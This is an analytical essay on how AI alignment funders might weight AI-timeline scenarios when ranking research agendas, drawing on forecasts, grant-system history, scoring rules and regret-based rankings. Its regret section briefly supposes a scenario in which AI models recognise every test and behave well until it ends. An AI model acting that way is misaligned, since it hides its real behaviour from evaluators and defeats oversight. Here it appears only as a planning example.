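Forecasters have produced many estimates for the probability half of the weight, but the estimates disagree by decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The milestone was AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

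A funder who adopted those dates would put at least three-quarters of the probability after 2036. If leverage were equal, theory would rank first in the invented table, as it does whenever the long timeline has at least 60% of the weight.

Five months later, the evaluation group METR published a report that led several forecasters to expect powerful AI much sooner. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.

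In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The survey's median date for a fairly similar milestone was 2050. A funder who put 65% on the short timeline would rank monitoring first, however it divided the remaining 35%.

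Others who read the METR report changed their forecasts less. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shortened his timelines considerably but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

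The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times and concern different milestones. The survey closed in May, before METR's report, and AI could automate research before it can do every office job cheaply. A funder should therefore tie the weights to one stated capability and use only forecasts of that capability.

Even a good forecast may not last through a funding round. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the November update, have revised theirs several times in 2026:

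- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.
- In November, they found that even the fastest of their August models had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred.

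Forecasts of benchmark results went out of date just as quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks the model completes at a given success rate. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours at 50% success. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she already considered her forecast much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

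Leverage estimates also go out of date. If a call closes in early 2027 and grantees can't hire until the summer, they have about 18 months left before 2029. A multiplier of 3 for that period may have been sensible for someone starting work in 2026, but for a slow grant it might be nearer to 1, which would put interpretability first in the earlier calculation.

Revising the weights whenever important news arrives is risky, though tempting when forecasts change quickly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues quickly published a response and warned that it might contain modelling errors. A funder that rewrote its weights that week would have relied on evidence that neither it nor most of its applicants could inspect.

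Short rounds are a better way to keep weights current than constant revision. If a funder makes decisions within three months and revises the weights before each call, the weights will sometimes fail to reflect a recent large surprise, but no applicant will have influenced when they change. For a longer round, the funder could specify in advance what kind of evidence would trigger an early revision, and let everyone resubmit if one occurs.

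### Staff, a forecasting panel or an outside committee

Staff can set weights quickly, and they know what their money can buy. But they talk to advocates all year, and many staff members have worked on one of the agendas. A small group's weights may also depend heavily on who is in it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

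A forecasting panel reduces that problem by asking many people, whose past predictions the organisers can check. It suits probabilities better than leverage, because nobody will observe what the same grant would have achieved on a timeline that didn't happen. Panels are also sensitive to wording. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the survey after a reader explained an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgments.

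An outside committee can give the weights more authority, though in a small field most qualified members will have a favourite agenda. US particle physics has dealt with a similar conflict by having different people write the scenarios and rank the work. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation periodically ask the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) to recommend which experiments to build. The panel consists largely of physicists, but the agencies supply the budget scenarios.

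P5's 2014 report, *Building for Discovery*, used two limited budgets and one with no fixed limit. It recommended building the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps distant galaxies, under the larger limited budget but not the smaller one. For the 2023 report, the agencies set two budget scenarios. One followed the spending levels Congress had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, and the other grew by 2% a year.

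These conditional rankings work without weights because Congress eventually sets a budget, and everyone can then see which scenario applies. An advocate for the galaxy survey could hope for the larger budget but couldn't obtain it by mentioning it in a proposal. An alignment funder can't wait in the same way, because it has to spend its money before it learns which timeline is real. It can still copy the division of labour by making sure that nobody who ranks agendas also writes the scenarios.

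In a reasonable arrangement, a panel would estimate the probabilities, and staff would estimate leverage and write down their reasons. A few people with no application in the round would check both. A funder too small for that could instead announce a formula, such as the average of two named forecasts on a set date. This would be crude, but it would stop staff from picking whichever forecast favours the agenda they already like.

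### Whether scenarios should have probabilities at all

Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC had published a set of emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, a commentary in Nature. He argued that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if the experts gave no probabilities, users would make up their own with less knowledge. He also showed that the apparent chance of crossing a warming threshold depended on how a reader chose to combine the scenarios with estimates of the climate's sensitivity.

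Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to develop the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a natural event from repeated observations, but that future emissions depend on choices people haven't yet made. Any probability assigned to a scenario would, in their view, be a subjective opinion, and could hide the uncertainty behind a false appearance of expertise.

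Their argument partly applies to AI, because when powerful AI arrives also depends on human decisions. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Zvi notes that companies or governments might limit the pace of development. A funder who ignores that condition will give the short timeline too much weight. The funder could instead list a slowdown as a separate scenario, or ask forecasters how likely one is and adjust their dates accordingly.

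But a grantmaker can't avoid weights the way scenario developers can. A climate modeller can run three pathways and report all the results. A funder that gives most of its money to monitoring and none to theory has acted as if early AI deserved most of the weight, even if no one wrote the figure down. Schneider's point therefore seems stronger for grants. If staff publish no weights, each reviewer will use private ones and each applicant will suggest convenient ones.

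### Lobbying, shared mistakes and false precision

Publishing weights would give advocates an obvious target, and a small change may be enough to alter the ranking. With tlevin's leverage figures, monitoring replaces evaluations in first place when the short timeline's share of decision importance rises from 15% to just over 20%, and many honest people disagree about that share by more than this.

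The funder can make this kind of lobbying easier to see. It can accept comments on the weights only in writing, publish them with each commenter's agenda, and close the comment period before it publishes any agenda scores. Advocates will still have a good idea of which timeline helps them, but unlike an applicant writing to a single reviewer, they will have to argue for it where rivals who want the opposite can see.

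Shared mistakes are harder to prevent. When applicants choose their own scenarios, their errors differ, and their grants may cover several futures by accident. If one large funder sets the weights and smaller funders copy them, an error could shift money and careers across the whole field. A researcher who leaves agent foundations after one bad round might not return when the weights change. Other funders could reduce this risk by making their own estimates before seeing the large funder's. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later. A whole field that followed one set of weights could make either mistake.

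The third objection is that a weight of 44% looks like a measurement, when in tlevin's calculation it comes from one person's rough view of decision importance and a survey about something slightly different. A funder can partly address this by publishing the ranking under a range of plausible figures. The table below shows which agenda comes first as the short timeline's importance and leverage change. The other two timelines keep their 45-to-40 split, and the long timeline keeps its leverage of one third.

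| Importance of short timeline | Leverage of 1 | Leverage of 3 | Leverage of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Interpretability | Evaluations | Evaluations |
| 15% | Interpretability | Evaluations | Monitoring |
| 25% | Evaluations | Monitoring | Monitoring |

Three agendas each rank first in at least one of the nine cases in the table, so the funder shouldn't tell an interpretability group that the ranking decisively counts against it. But evaluations rank first or second in every case, and theory always ranks last. Those results are safer grounds for a decision than the 0.39-point gap between evaluations and monitoring.

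Theory's rank depends on the leverage assigned to each timeline, which the table holds fixed. Under the 15/45/40 split, theory would rise to third if all three timelines had equal leverage, and to first if the long timeline had about twice the leverage of the others. A fair test has to vary the assumption that hurts the losing agenda most, so the funder should ask theorists which figure they dispute and also publish the ranking with that figure changed.

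Ranges don't fix a bad scenario list, and the true value may lie outside them. If applicants may cite any cell in the table, they can also pick the one that most favors their proposal, just as others did with the original list of scenarios. The funder should therefore name one central set of weights for ranking proposals, and use the range only to decide how much confidence the ranking deserves.

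## Requiring applicants to justify their scenario

Fixed weights determine how much each scenario counts, but not how much a particular project would achieve in each one. The applicant usually knows more about that than the funder, so it makes sense to ask her. But she also wants the grant, so she has a reason to slant her answer.

No alignment funder seems to have made applicants justify a scenario, so any form for doing so is untested. The evidence in this section comes from two recent calls for alignment research, other grant systems and US astronomy.

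### What two recent calls ask for

The Alignment Project is an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the fund's first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, more than 60 projects shared over £27 million. The fund has since closed, and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

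Applicants began with a short expression of interest. Under the five criteria in AISI's *How to apply*, a proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team and its requested resources should be likely to deliver. None of the criteria concerns when powerful AI will arrive or how likely a given danger is. The fields in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* include 500 words on the problem, 500 on "deliverables and timeline" (meaning the project's own schedule) and 200 on the budget.

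An applicant could still use a scenario to explain why the problem mattered, and no field in the application required her to say how likely it was. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one applicant asked how the selection board would balance immediate impact against longer-term effects, and AISI answered that the board would consider both and favour neither. AISI also warned in *Our priority research areas* that the amount of detail it gave on an area did not indicate the area's importance. Without a ranking or a list of scenarios, applicants had little opportunity for scenario shopping, but reviewers had no shared way to compare a project that would produce benefits in 2028 with one that would produce them in 2045.

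Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic science funder, took proposals until May 2026 for projects of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more. Its reviewers consider fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost effectiveness. For potential impact, they look for a "plausible argument" that success would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI. This is the closest either call comes to a question about scenarios, and applicants can make that argument without giving a date or a probability.

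Schmidt Sciences also says that one common reason proposals fail is that applicants don't state clearly what would happen if the project succeeded and what anyone would learn if it failed. Funders could add a scenario question about how valuable success would be if AI arrived earlier or later than the applicant expects.

The third of three aims in the agenda behind the call, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), includes overseeing AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. Schmidt Sciences thinks people already use AI for tasks they can't fully check, so an applicant can choose this aim without committing to a particular timeline, even though it sounds like a scenario.

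### A one-page form

A funder could get most of what it needs from five questions and about 350 words:

1. Which of the listed scenarios does your project mainly address, and what else has to be true for the project to work?
2. How likely do you think that scenario is? Give your best evidence for the figure and the best evidence against it.
3. How valuable would your project be in each listed scenario, from 0 to 10? Give a one-sentence reason for each score.
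4. What is the break-even weight on your scenario, and why might the scenario deserve that much?
5. What could you observe before the grant ends that would change your answer to question 2, and what would you then do differently?

The second half of question 1 is meant to identify extra assumptions that can lower a bet's probability from 30% to 2.7%. For each assumption, the applicant should say how likely it is if the previous ones hold.

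Reviewers will probably learn the most from question 3, which requires an applicant who cites the long timeline to score her agenda on the short one too. Reviewers should write down their own score before reading hers, then compare the two. In the four-agenda table, theory scores 1 on the short timeline and has a break-even weight of 0.54 on the long one. If a theorist persuades reviewers to raise the 1 to a 4, the break-even weight falls to 0.43, and her case looks much better even though she hasn't argued anything about when AI will arrive.

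The funder should supply a spreadsheet that calculates the break-even weight from the answers to question 3, because few applicants will want to do the algebra. The spreadsheet should also show the funder's fixed weight beside the result. An applicant can dispute the fixed weight, but she can't change it for her own proposal.

### A weak answer and a strong one

Suppose a theorist applies to the funder in the four-agenda example, whose long timeline starts in 2037. Here are two ways she might fill in the form.

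| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and assumptions | AI arrives late. | AI research is not fully automated before 2037. A developer must also adopt our theory, which I think is 30% likely if we succeed. |
| Probability and evidence | Many experts expect this. | 15%. The experts in a June survey gave a median date of 2050 for a broader milestone. METR's November report points to much earlier dates, and I give it more weight. |
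| Value in each scenario | Very high if AI arrives late. | Short 1, medium 4, long 9. On the short timeline nobody would have time to use the results. |
| Break-even weight | Left blank | 0.54. At 15%, a grant would have to do 6.6 times as much good on the long timeline as on each of the others. I would argue for three times. |
| What would change my mind | New evidence about AI progress | If METR's time horizon for public models passes 160 hours by the end of 2027, I will cut the 15% to 5% and spend the second year preparing our results for AI systems to finish. |

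The strong answer helps the applicant less. If the other two timelines split the remaining 85% equally, her figures give the long timeline a weight of about 0.35. At that weight, theory scores 4.75 and ranks last of the four agendas. If a funder wants answers like this, it can't penalise applicants for giving them.

Reviewers should therefore mark the reasoning separately from the project. They could give each answer 0 if it is missing or too vague to check, 1 if it is specific but poorly supported, and 2 if it is specific, supported and consistent with the others. The weak version might get 2 out of 10 and the strong one 9. Applicants would need at least 6 to pass, and those who fell short could revise once. AISI already requires applicants to pass all five of its criteria, so a sixth would fit its process.

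An applicant should earn no more marks for giving her scenario a high probability than a low one. Once she has passed, the funder should ignore her stated probability and rank her project by the reviewers' own scores and the fixed weights.

Reviewers can check some answers against each other. Suppose the theorist thinks METR's figure is 80% likely to pass 160 hours in time. She says that this would cut her 15% to 5%. For the average to come out at 15%, the chance of late arrival would have to jump to 55% if the figure fell short:

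0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.15

If that seems absurd to her, her estimate should already be below 15%. This is a good interview question because someone who has thought about the forecast can answer it quickly.

Applicants will still slant their answers if the answers help to win grants, and many will give them little thought if the answers only have to meet a low standard.

### How impact statements became a ritual

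British and Australian research funders similarly spent years requiring applicants to describe the benefits their research might bring outside universities. UK funders called this description a "Pathways to Impact" statement. Social Science Space's *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (2020) points out that impact is only a prediction when researchers apply.

*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) examined what 50 academics in the UK and Australia said about writing impact statements. Many admitted to embellishing them. One UK professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies," a remark the two researchers repeated in *Impact sensationalism* (2016). Another academic didn't believe their own claims but said that making them would help to get the money. According to Times Higher Education, an Australian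 professor told the researchers that it was virtually impossible to write a proposal for the national research council without lying.

The people under the most strain worked in theoretical and "blue skies" fields, where any practical benefit was distant. An agent foundations group would be in much the same position if it had to explain on a form how its work helps before 2029.

Officially, UK applicants who saw no route to impact could use the statement to explain why, and the funders said that excellent research came first and impact second. But the academics disagreed about whether impact decided grants, and Chubb and Watermeyer found little evidence either way. An applicant who doesn't know whether admitting she sees no route to impact will lose her the grant has good reason to claim one. The scenario form carries the same risk, so the funder should publish the marking scheme and, after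 each round, examples of winning projects whose applicants gave their scenario a low probability.

Some interviewees saw the statements as imaginative storytelling, not lying. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that only a few proposals went too far and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. Chubb and Watermeyer complained that some headlines about their findings were sensational. They recorded how academics felt about their statements but did not check the statements against later results, so nobody can tell from the interviews what share were false.

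UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees Britain's public research funders, dropped the impact statements from 1 March 2020. *Pathways to Impact* (2020), a notice for applicants to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, gives UKRI's stated reasons. UKRI wanted to cut bureaucracy, and it believed that researchers had absorbed the idea after more than a decade, so a separate section was no longer necessary. It did not say that the statements had become a formality. According to *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*, from the University of Westminster's research office, UKRI had explained that the statements were of little benefit in making funding decisions.

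The engineering council moved impact into its general assessment of quality and let reviewers judge what suited each discipline. UKRI later consulted researchers on how well this was working. A funder could treat scenarios in the same way, but it would then return to free text in which each applicant mentions only the future that suits her. If staff find the written answers useless, they should drop them and keep the scores for every scenario.

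Those scores are the main reason to expect the form to do better than impact statements, which let applicants tell one favourable story. The form also requires the unfavourable part, and reviewers can compare it with their own table.

### What cheap drafting does to a written answer

An applicant can now have an AI system write a fluent case for any scenario on the list. The best evidence on AI-assisted proposals comes from a Northwestern University study, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The study covers confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, that two large US universities sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) from 2021 to 2025. It also covers the public record of every award the two agencies made in those years.

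The researchers estimated AI use by having an OpenAI model rewrite grant abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and comparing the words in the two versions. They then looked for the model's word patterns in later abstracts. The estimates rose sharply from 2023, and proposals split into a group with almost no sign of AI and a group in which AI had altered roughly 10% to 15% of the sentences.

The main results compare a proposal or award at the 75th percentile of AI use with one at the 25th.

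| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from the two universities | 4,100 | 1,600 |
| Public awards | 74,000 | 57,000 |
| Chance of funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
| Publications from awards | About 5% more | No significant difference |

"Distinctiveness" is how far an abstract's content lies from what the agency funded the previous year. To see whether AI had merely made the wording more alike, Qian and colleagues also measured the rewritten 2021 abstracts. These were about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the ideas had converged and not just the language.

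The researchers compared each investigator's proposals with their other proposals, so the results don't simply reflect better scientists using more AI. But investigators may use AI most on their safer projects, and Qian and colleagues warn against reading the results as cause and effect. They had proposals from only two universities and saw only the abstracts. They also don't know why the agencies differ. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* quotes Qian's guess that NIH reviewers may reward incremental, feasible projects, which AI drafting makes easier to present in the expected form.

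None of these proposals had a scenario question, but the convergence is still a warning for a funder that plans to publish successful applications. AI tools could pick up which scenarios and probabilities appeared in funded applications, and applicants could drift towards them without deciding to shop for a scenario.

Quick drafting also removes a filter, because applications used to take so long to write that people with little chance often didn't bother. In *Designing Scientific Grants* (2024), Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser cite a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on one application. They also describe a model where researchers know how good their projects are but the funder sees only a noisy signal. In their model, a noisier signal makes success depend less on merit, so more people with weak projects apply. If reviewers give marks for a persuasive scenario essay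 and anyone can produce one in minutes, the essay adds noise.

Applications are already rising fast. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for one British fellowship scheme to 142% for a European one. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who reported the figures, think AI is responsible for a significant part of the rise, though they accept there could be other explanations.

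Because drafting takes so little effort, a group could submit a version of its project for each scenario. AISI accepted several expressions of interest from the same applicant if each was distinct, and Schmidt Sciences also allows more than one proposal. A funder that asks about scenarios should count two proposals as the same if only the scenario and its justification differ.

Banning AI in applications is unlikely to help. The NIH said in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, but Rees and Wilsdon think funders couldn't enforce a ban. Schmidt Sciences permits AI drafting and holds the lead researcher responsible for accuracy (*Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

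It would be more useful to ask for evidence that applicants can't produce just by writing well. Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders use AI to check an applicant's claims against her record. Staff could also look for her public forecasts and ask about any large difference between them and the scenario in her application. They could interview each shortlisted applicant for 15 minutes about the scenario in which her project scores worst. She can prepare with AI, but she will at least have had to think about that scenario.

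### Paying for honest forecasts

A funder could try to make exaggeration expensive. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an applicant believes her scenario has probability p, reports r, and will owe K times her Brier score. Her expected penalty is

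K[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = K[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²]

She can't avoid the first term on the right, but the second is zero if she reports the probability she believes. If K is £10,000, an applicant who believes 20% and reports 60% adds £10,000 × 0.4² = £1,600 to her expected penalty.

If reporting 60% raises her chance of a £500,000 grant by 5 percentage points, it gains her an expected £25,000. It would lose her money on average only if K exceeded £25,000 / 0.16, or about £156,000.

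Even that would only stop her from going as far as 60%. If her chance of the grant rises steadily with the probability she reports, at the same rate of 5 points for every 40, she could do better with a smaller exaggeration.

| Maximum penalty (K) | Most profitable report | Expected penalty if honest | Penalty if honest and the scenario comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 100% | £1,600 | £6,400 |
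| £156,250 | 40% | £25,000 | £100,000 |
| £625,000 | 25% | £100,000 | £400,000 |

To limit the exaggeration to 5 points, the funder would need a maximum penalty larger than the grant. Even worse, honest applicants pay too, as the last two columns show. A theorist who truthfully says 20% would owe £100,000 under the middle penalty if AI did arrive late, which is the scenario where her work is most useful.

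These figures assume that a £500,000 grant is worth £500,000 to the applicant. But most of it pays for research, and if she values it at £100,000, the £156,000 threshold falls to about £31,000. The figures also assume that unsuccessful applicants pay too, and few people would apply on those terms. If only winners pay and exaggerating increases her chance of winning from 20% to 25%, the threshold rises to about £521,000.

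The funder could pay a bonus for accuracy instead of charging a penalty. With K at £156,250, a bonus of K minus the Brier penalty would pay the honest theorist £131,250 on average, more than a quarter of the grant.

The penalty may also come long after the grant ends. AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, and Schmidt Sciences funds one to three years, but nobody can confirm before 2037 that AI has arrived late. By then the group may have broken up. If the theorist discounts future costs at 5% a year, a penalty due in ten years would have to be about £255,000 to deter her as much as £156,000 today. An early arrival would settle every timeline at once, while someone who bets on a late one has to wait. Some threat models may never be settled, because people could prevent the danger and still disagree about whether it had been real.

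Staff could score applicants on forecasts that resolve during the grant, such as what METR's time horizon will be in a year. That would be a useful test of who follows AI progress closely. It wouldn't show whether they had been honest about 2037, because an applicant could forecast next year carefully and exaggerate everything after it.

The cheaper solution is to remove the £25,000 gain by leaving the stated probability out of the ranking. Applicants would then have little to gain by inflating it, and a small prize for accurate short-term forecasts might be enough to make them take the question seriously. Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects in one-year instalments that depend on progress. A funder that works this way could ask for an updated forecast each year, provided that it doesn't cut off people who report that their scenario has become less likely, which would give grantees a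 reason to make every update optimistic.

### Having someone else check the claims

US astronomers faced a similar problem with costs. Every ten years a survey committee ranks proposed telescopes and space missions, and the teams proposing them have an incentive to make them look cheap. In 2008 Congress required independent reviews of the cost and technical readiness of proposed NASA missions. The 2010 astronomy survey was the first to include these reviews, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013).

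National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010) explains that the survey organisers chose the Aerospace Corporation as a contractor by competition, and that it worked in parallel with the committee. Its analysts put missions of very different maturity through one standard process. National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) describes their method, which allows for cost growth in past missions. The organisers of the next survey kept the arrangement, and an appendix to National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) covers that survey's version.

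The National Academies later wrote that the steps that NASA, Congress and the surveys had taken after earlier overruns were producing good results, though the Academies were judging several reforms together. Costs can still rise after an independent estimate. The Aerospace Corporation's 2015 estimate for the WFIRST space telescope led to a figure of $2.0 billion to $2.3 billion, and SpaceNews reported the next year that the cost might have risen by up to 25%. Such a rise doesn't prove the estimate was poor, since a mission's design can change.

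An alignment funder can copy the separation between the people who propose, check and rank. AISI did part of this by giving each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor to help improve the proposal, then keeping the sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". Whoever checks the scenario claims should be neither a sponsor nor a panel member.

The checker would have less evidence than a cost analyst, who can look up what dozens of earlier missions cost. Nobody has a record of how much past alignment grants achieved on timelines that did or didn't happen. So the checker should assess only whether the cited forecasts concern the same capability as the scenario, whether the arithmetic is right, whether the applicant has left out an assumption, and whether the time needed for hiring and research fits the claimed date.

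The checking is manageable if it covers only shortlisted proposals. At two hours each, AISI's 101 shortlisted proposals would have taken about 200 hours, compared with 1,600 for all 800. The checker doesn't need to assess a scenario's probability for each proposal, because the funder does that once when it sets the weights.

### The burden on newcomers and small teams

AISI said it welcomed people who had never considered alignment before, and that it had no preference between large teams and single researchers. Schmidt Sciences accepts junior faculty who can show they can deliver. A form that asks about AI timelines could put off these applicants. A mathematician may have an excellent idea for proving things about AI systems but no opinion on whether AI research will be automated by 2029. People who have spent years in the field know the standard forecasts and what reviewers think of them,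 and large organisations can pay someone to write the answers.

AI drafting narrows that gap a little by giving newcomers cheap help with the conventions. Financial penalties would widen it, because a big institute could absorb a £100,000 charge for an honest forecast and a two-person team could not.

The questions also take applicants time to answer. The three main written answers on AISI's first form could total at most 1,200 words, so another 350 would have raised the limit by 29%. If the five questions took three hours, 800 applicants would have spent 2,400 hours on them, and more than nine in ten would have received no grant.

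Asking only shortlisted applicants would cut this to about 300 hours, but a convenient scenario might already have helped some of them reach the shortlist. As a compromise, the funder could ask every applicant for the scores in question 3, without the reasons, and leave the other questions until the second stage. Research sponsors could help newcomers with those questions, as AISI's sponsors already did with methods and budgets.

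For question 2, the form should also have a box for "I have no independent view and accept the funder's probability". Applicants who tick it should get full marks, since the funder would learn nothing about the mathematician's proof from her guess about 2029.

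## Dividing the budget by scenario or funding work that suits several

Applicants would have less to justify if naming a scenario gained them little. A funder can reduce the gain by giving each scenario its own budget, ranking agendas by how they do in their least favourable scenario, or holding back money until an agreed event occurs. All three designs are untested in alignment funding, and the evidence on them comes from calculations on the invented scores, British electricity planning and US space science.

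### A separate budget for each scenario

A funder that divides its budget by scenario sets the amounts before anyone applies, and each proposal competes only for the money set aside for one scenario. A theorist can still point out that her agenda ranks first if AI arrives late, but she can compete only for the late-arrival money. That sum stays the same even if twice as many theorists apply.

Suppose the funder in the four-agenda example has £10 million and divides it among the timelines using the leverage-adjusted weights based on tlevin's figures. The short and medium timelines get about £4.35 million each, and the long one gets £1.3 million. If every agenda has plenty of good proposals, all the short-timeline money goes to monitoring, the medium-timeline money to interpretability and the long-timeline money to theory.

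Advocates also gain less when the budget is divided by scenario. Suppose a small rise in the short timeline's importance, say from 15% to 21%, moves monitoring to the top of a single ranking. If the funder puts all its money on the top agenda, monitoring goes from nothing to £10 million. With separate budgets, the same rise increases monitoring's share from 44% to 54%.

Applicants could still shop for the least crowded budget. An interpretability group that faces twenty strong rivals for the medium-timeline money might present its work as a late-arrival project, because interpretability scores a respectable 6 there and few theorists may have applied. The funder can prevent this by having its staff, rather than applicants, enter every proposal for every budget, using the reviewers' scores, and by funding each proposal at most once.

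The drawback is that evaluations get nothing, although they have the highest weighted score of the four agendas. They rank second on the short and medium timelines and third on the long one, so they get funded only if the specialized agendas ranked above them run out of good proposals.

This wastes money if returns are constant, meaning that the second million does as much good as the first. A pound spent on monitoring does some good on every timeline, so its value is monitoring's weighted score, whichever budget it came from. The whole split is therefore worth

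0.435 × 6.35 + 0.435 × 6.00 + 0.129 × 3.34 ≈ 5.8

while giving everything to evaluations is worth 6.7.

But returns usually diminish, because an agenda has only so many capable researchers and the best projects tend to get money first. Suppose each score describes what an agenda would achieve with the full £10 million, and that an agenda with a share s of the money achieves √s times as much. An agenda with a quarter of the money would then achieve half as much as it would with all of it.

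| Division of the money | Constant returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to evaluations | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Split by scenario | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| One third to evaluations, the rest split by scenario | 6.1 | 11.5 |

The split by scenario now beats funding evaluations alone by a wide margin, and it could still do so if returns diminished more slowly. If the good an agenda does grows as a power of its budget, the split is better whenever doubling the budget multiplies that good by less than about 1.8. Nobody has measured how much more good doubling a budget does in alignment research.

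The last row of the table is better still, and it is almost exactly the best possible division under square-root returns, which would give evaluations 34%. A reserve for robust agendas helps because dividing money strictly by scenario weight is ideal only in a special case. Work for one scenario has to be useless in all the others, and each doubling of a scenario's budget has to add the same amount of good there. The funder then chooses budget shares b₁, b₂ and b₃ to maximise

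w₁ log b₁ + w₂ log b₂ + w₃ log b₃

and the answer is to set each share equal to its weight. Evaluations break the first condition, since they score at least 5 on every timeline.

The reserve needs its own rule for choosing winners. If staff award it to whichever agenda has the highest score in any scenario, the specialists will win that money as well.

### Ranking by the worst score or the largest regret

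One possible rule is to judge each agenda by its lowest score in any scenario. Another uses regret, which is how far an agenda falls short of the best agenda in the same scenario:

regret = best score in the scenario − this agenda's score

The funder finds each agenda's largest regret across the scenarios and prefers the agenda whose largest regret is smallest. On the short timeline, for example, monitoring scores 9 and evaluations score 7, so a funder who backed evaluations has a regret of 2 points.

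| Agenda | Worst score | Regret, short | Regret, medium | Regret, long | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Theory | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Evaluations rank first under both rules, with a worst score of 5 and a maximum regret of 4. An applicant gains nothing by citing her best scenario, because the most it can earn her under either rule is a regret of zero. Neither rule requires the funder to weight the scenarios, which makes both attractive to a board that can't agree on when AI will arrive.

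However, the winner depends heavily on which scenarios the funder lists. Suppose an interpretability advocate persuades the funder to add a fourth scenario, in which models recognise every test and behave well until it is over. Interpretability scores 9 there, monitoring and theory 5, and evaluations 1. Evaluations now have a worst score of 1 and a maximum regret of 8, while interpretability still has a worst score of 4 and a maximum regret of 5, so it ranks first under both rules. It would rank first even if everyone at the funder gave the new scenario a 1% chance. In a weighted ranking, the scenario would need about 8.5% of the weight to put interpretability first.

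A theory advocate would need a more extreme scenario, such as AI built on undiscovered principles, where theory scores 10 and everything else scores 0. Theory would then win under both rules, even though it would be nearly useless on the short timeline.

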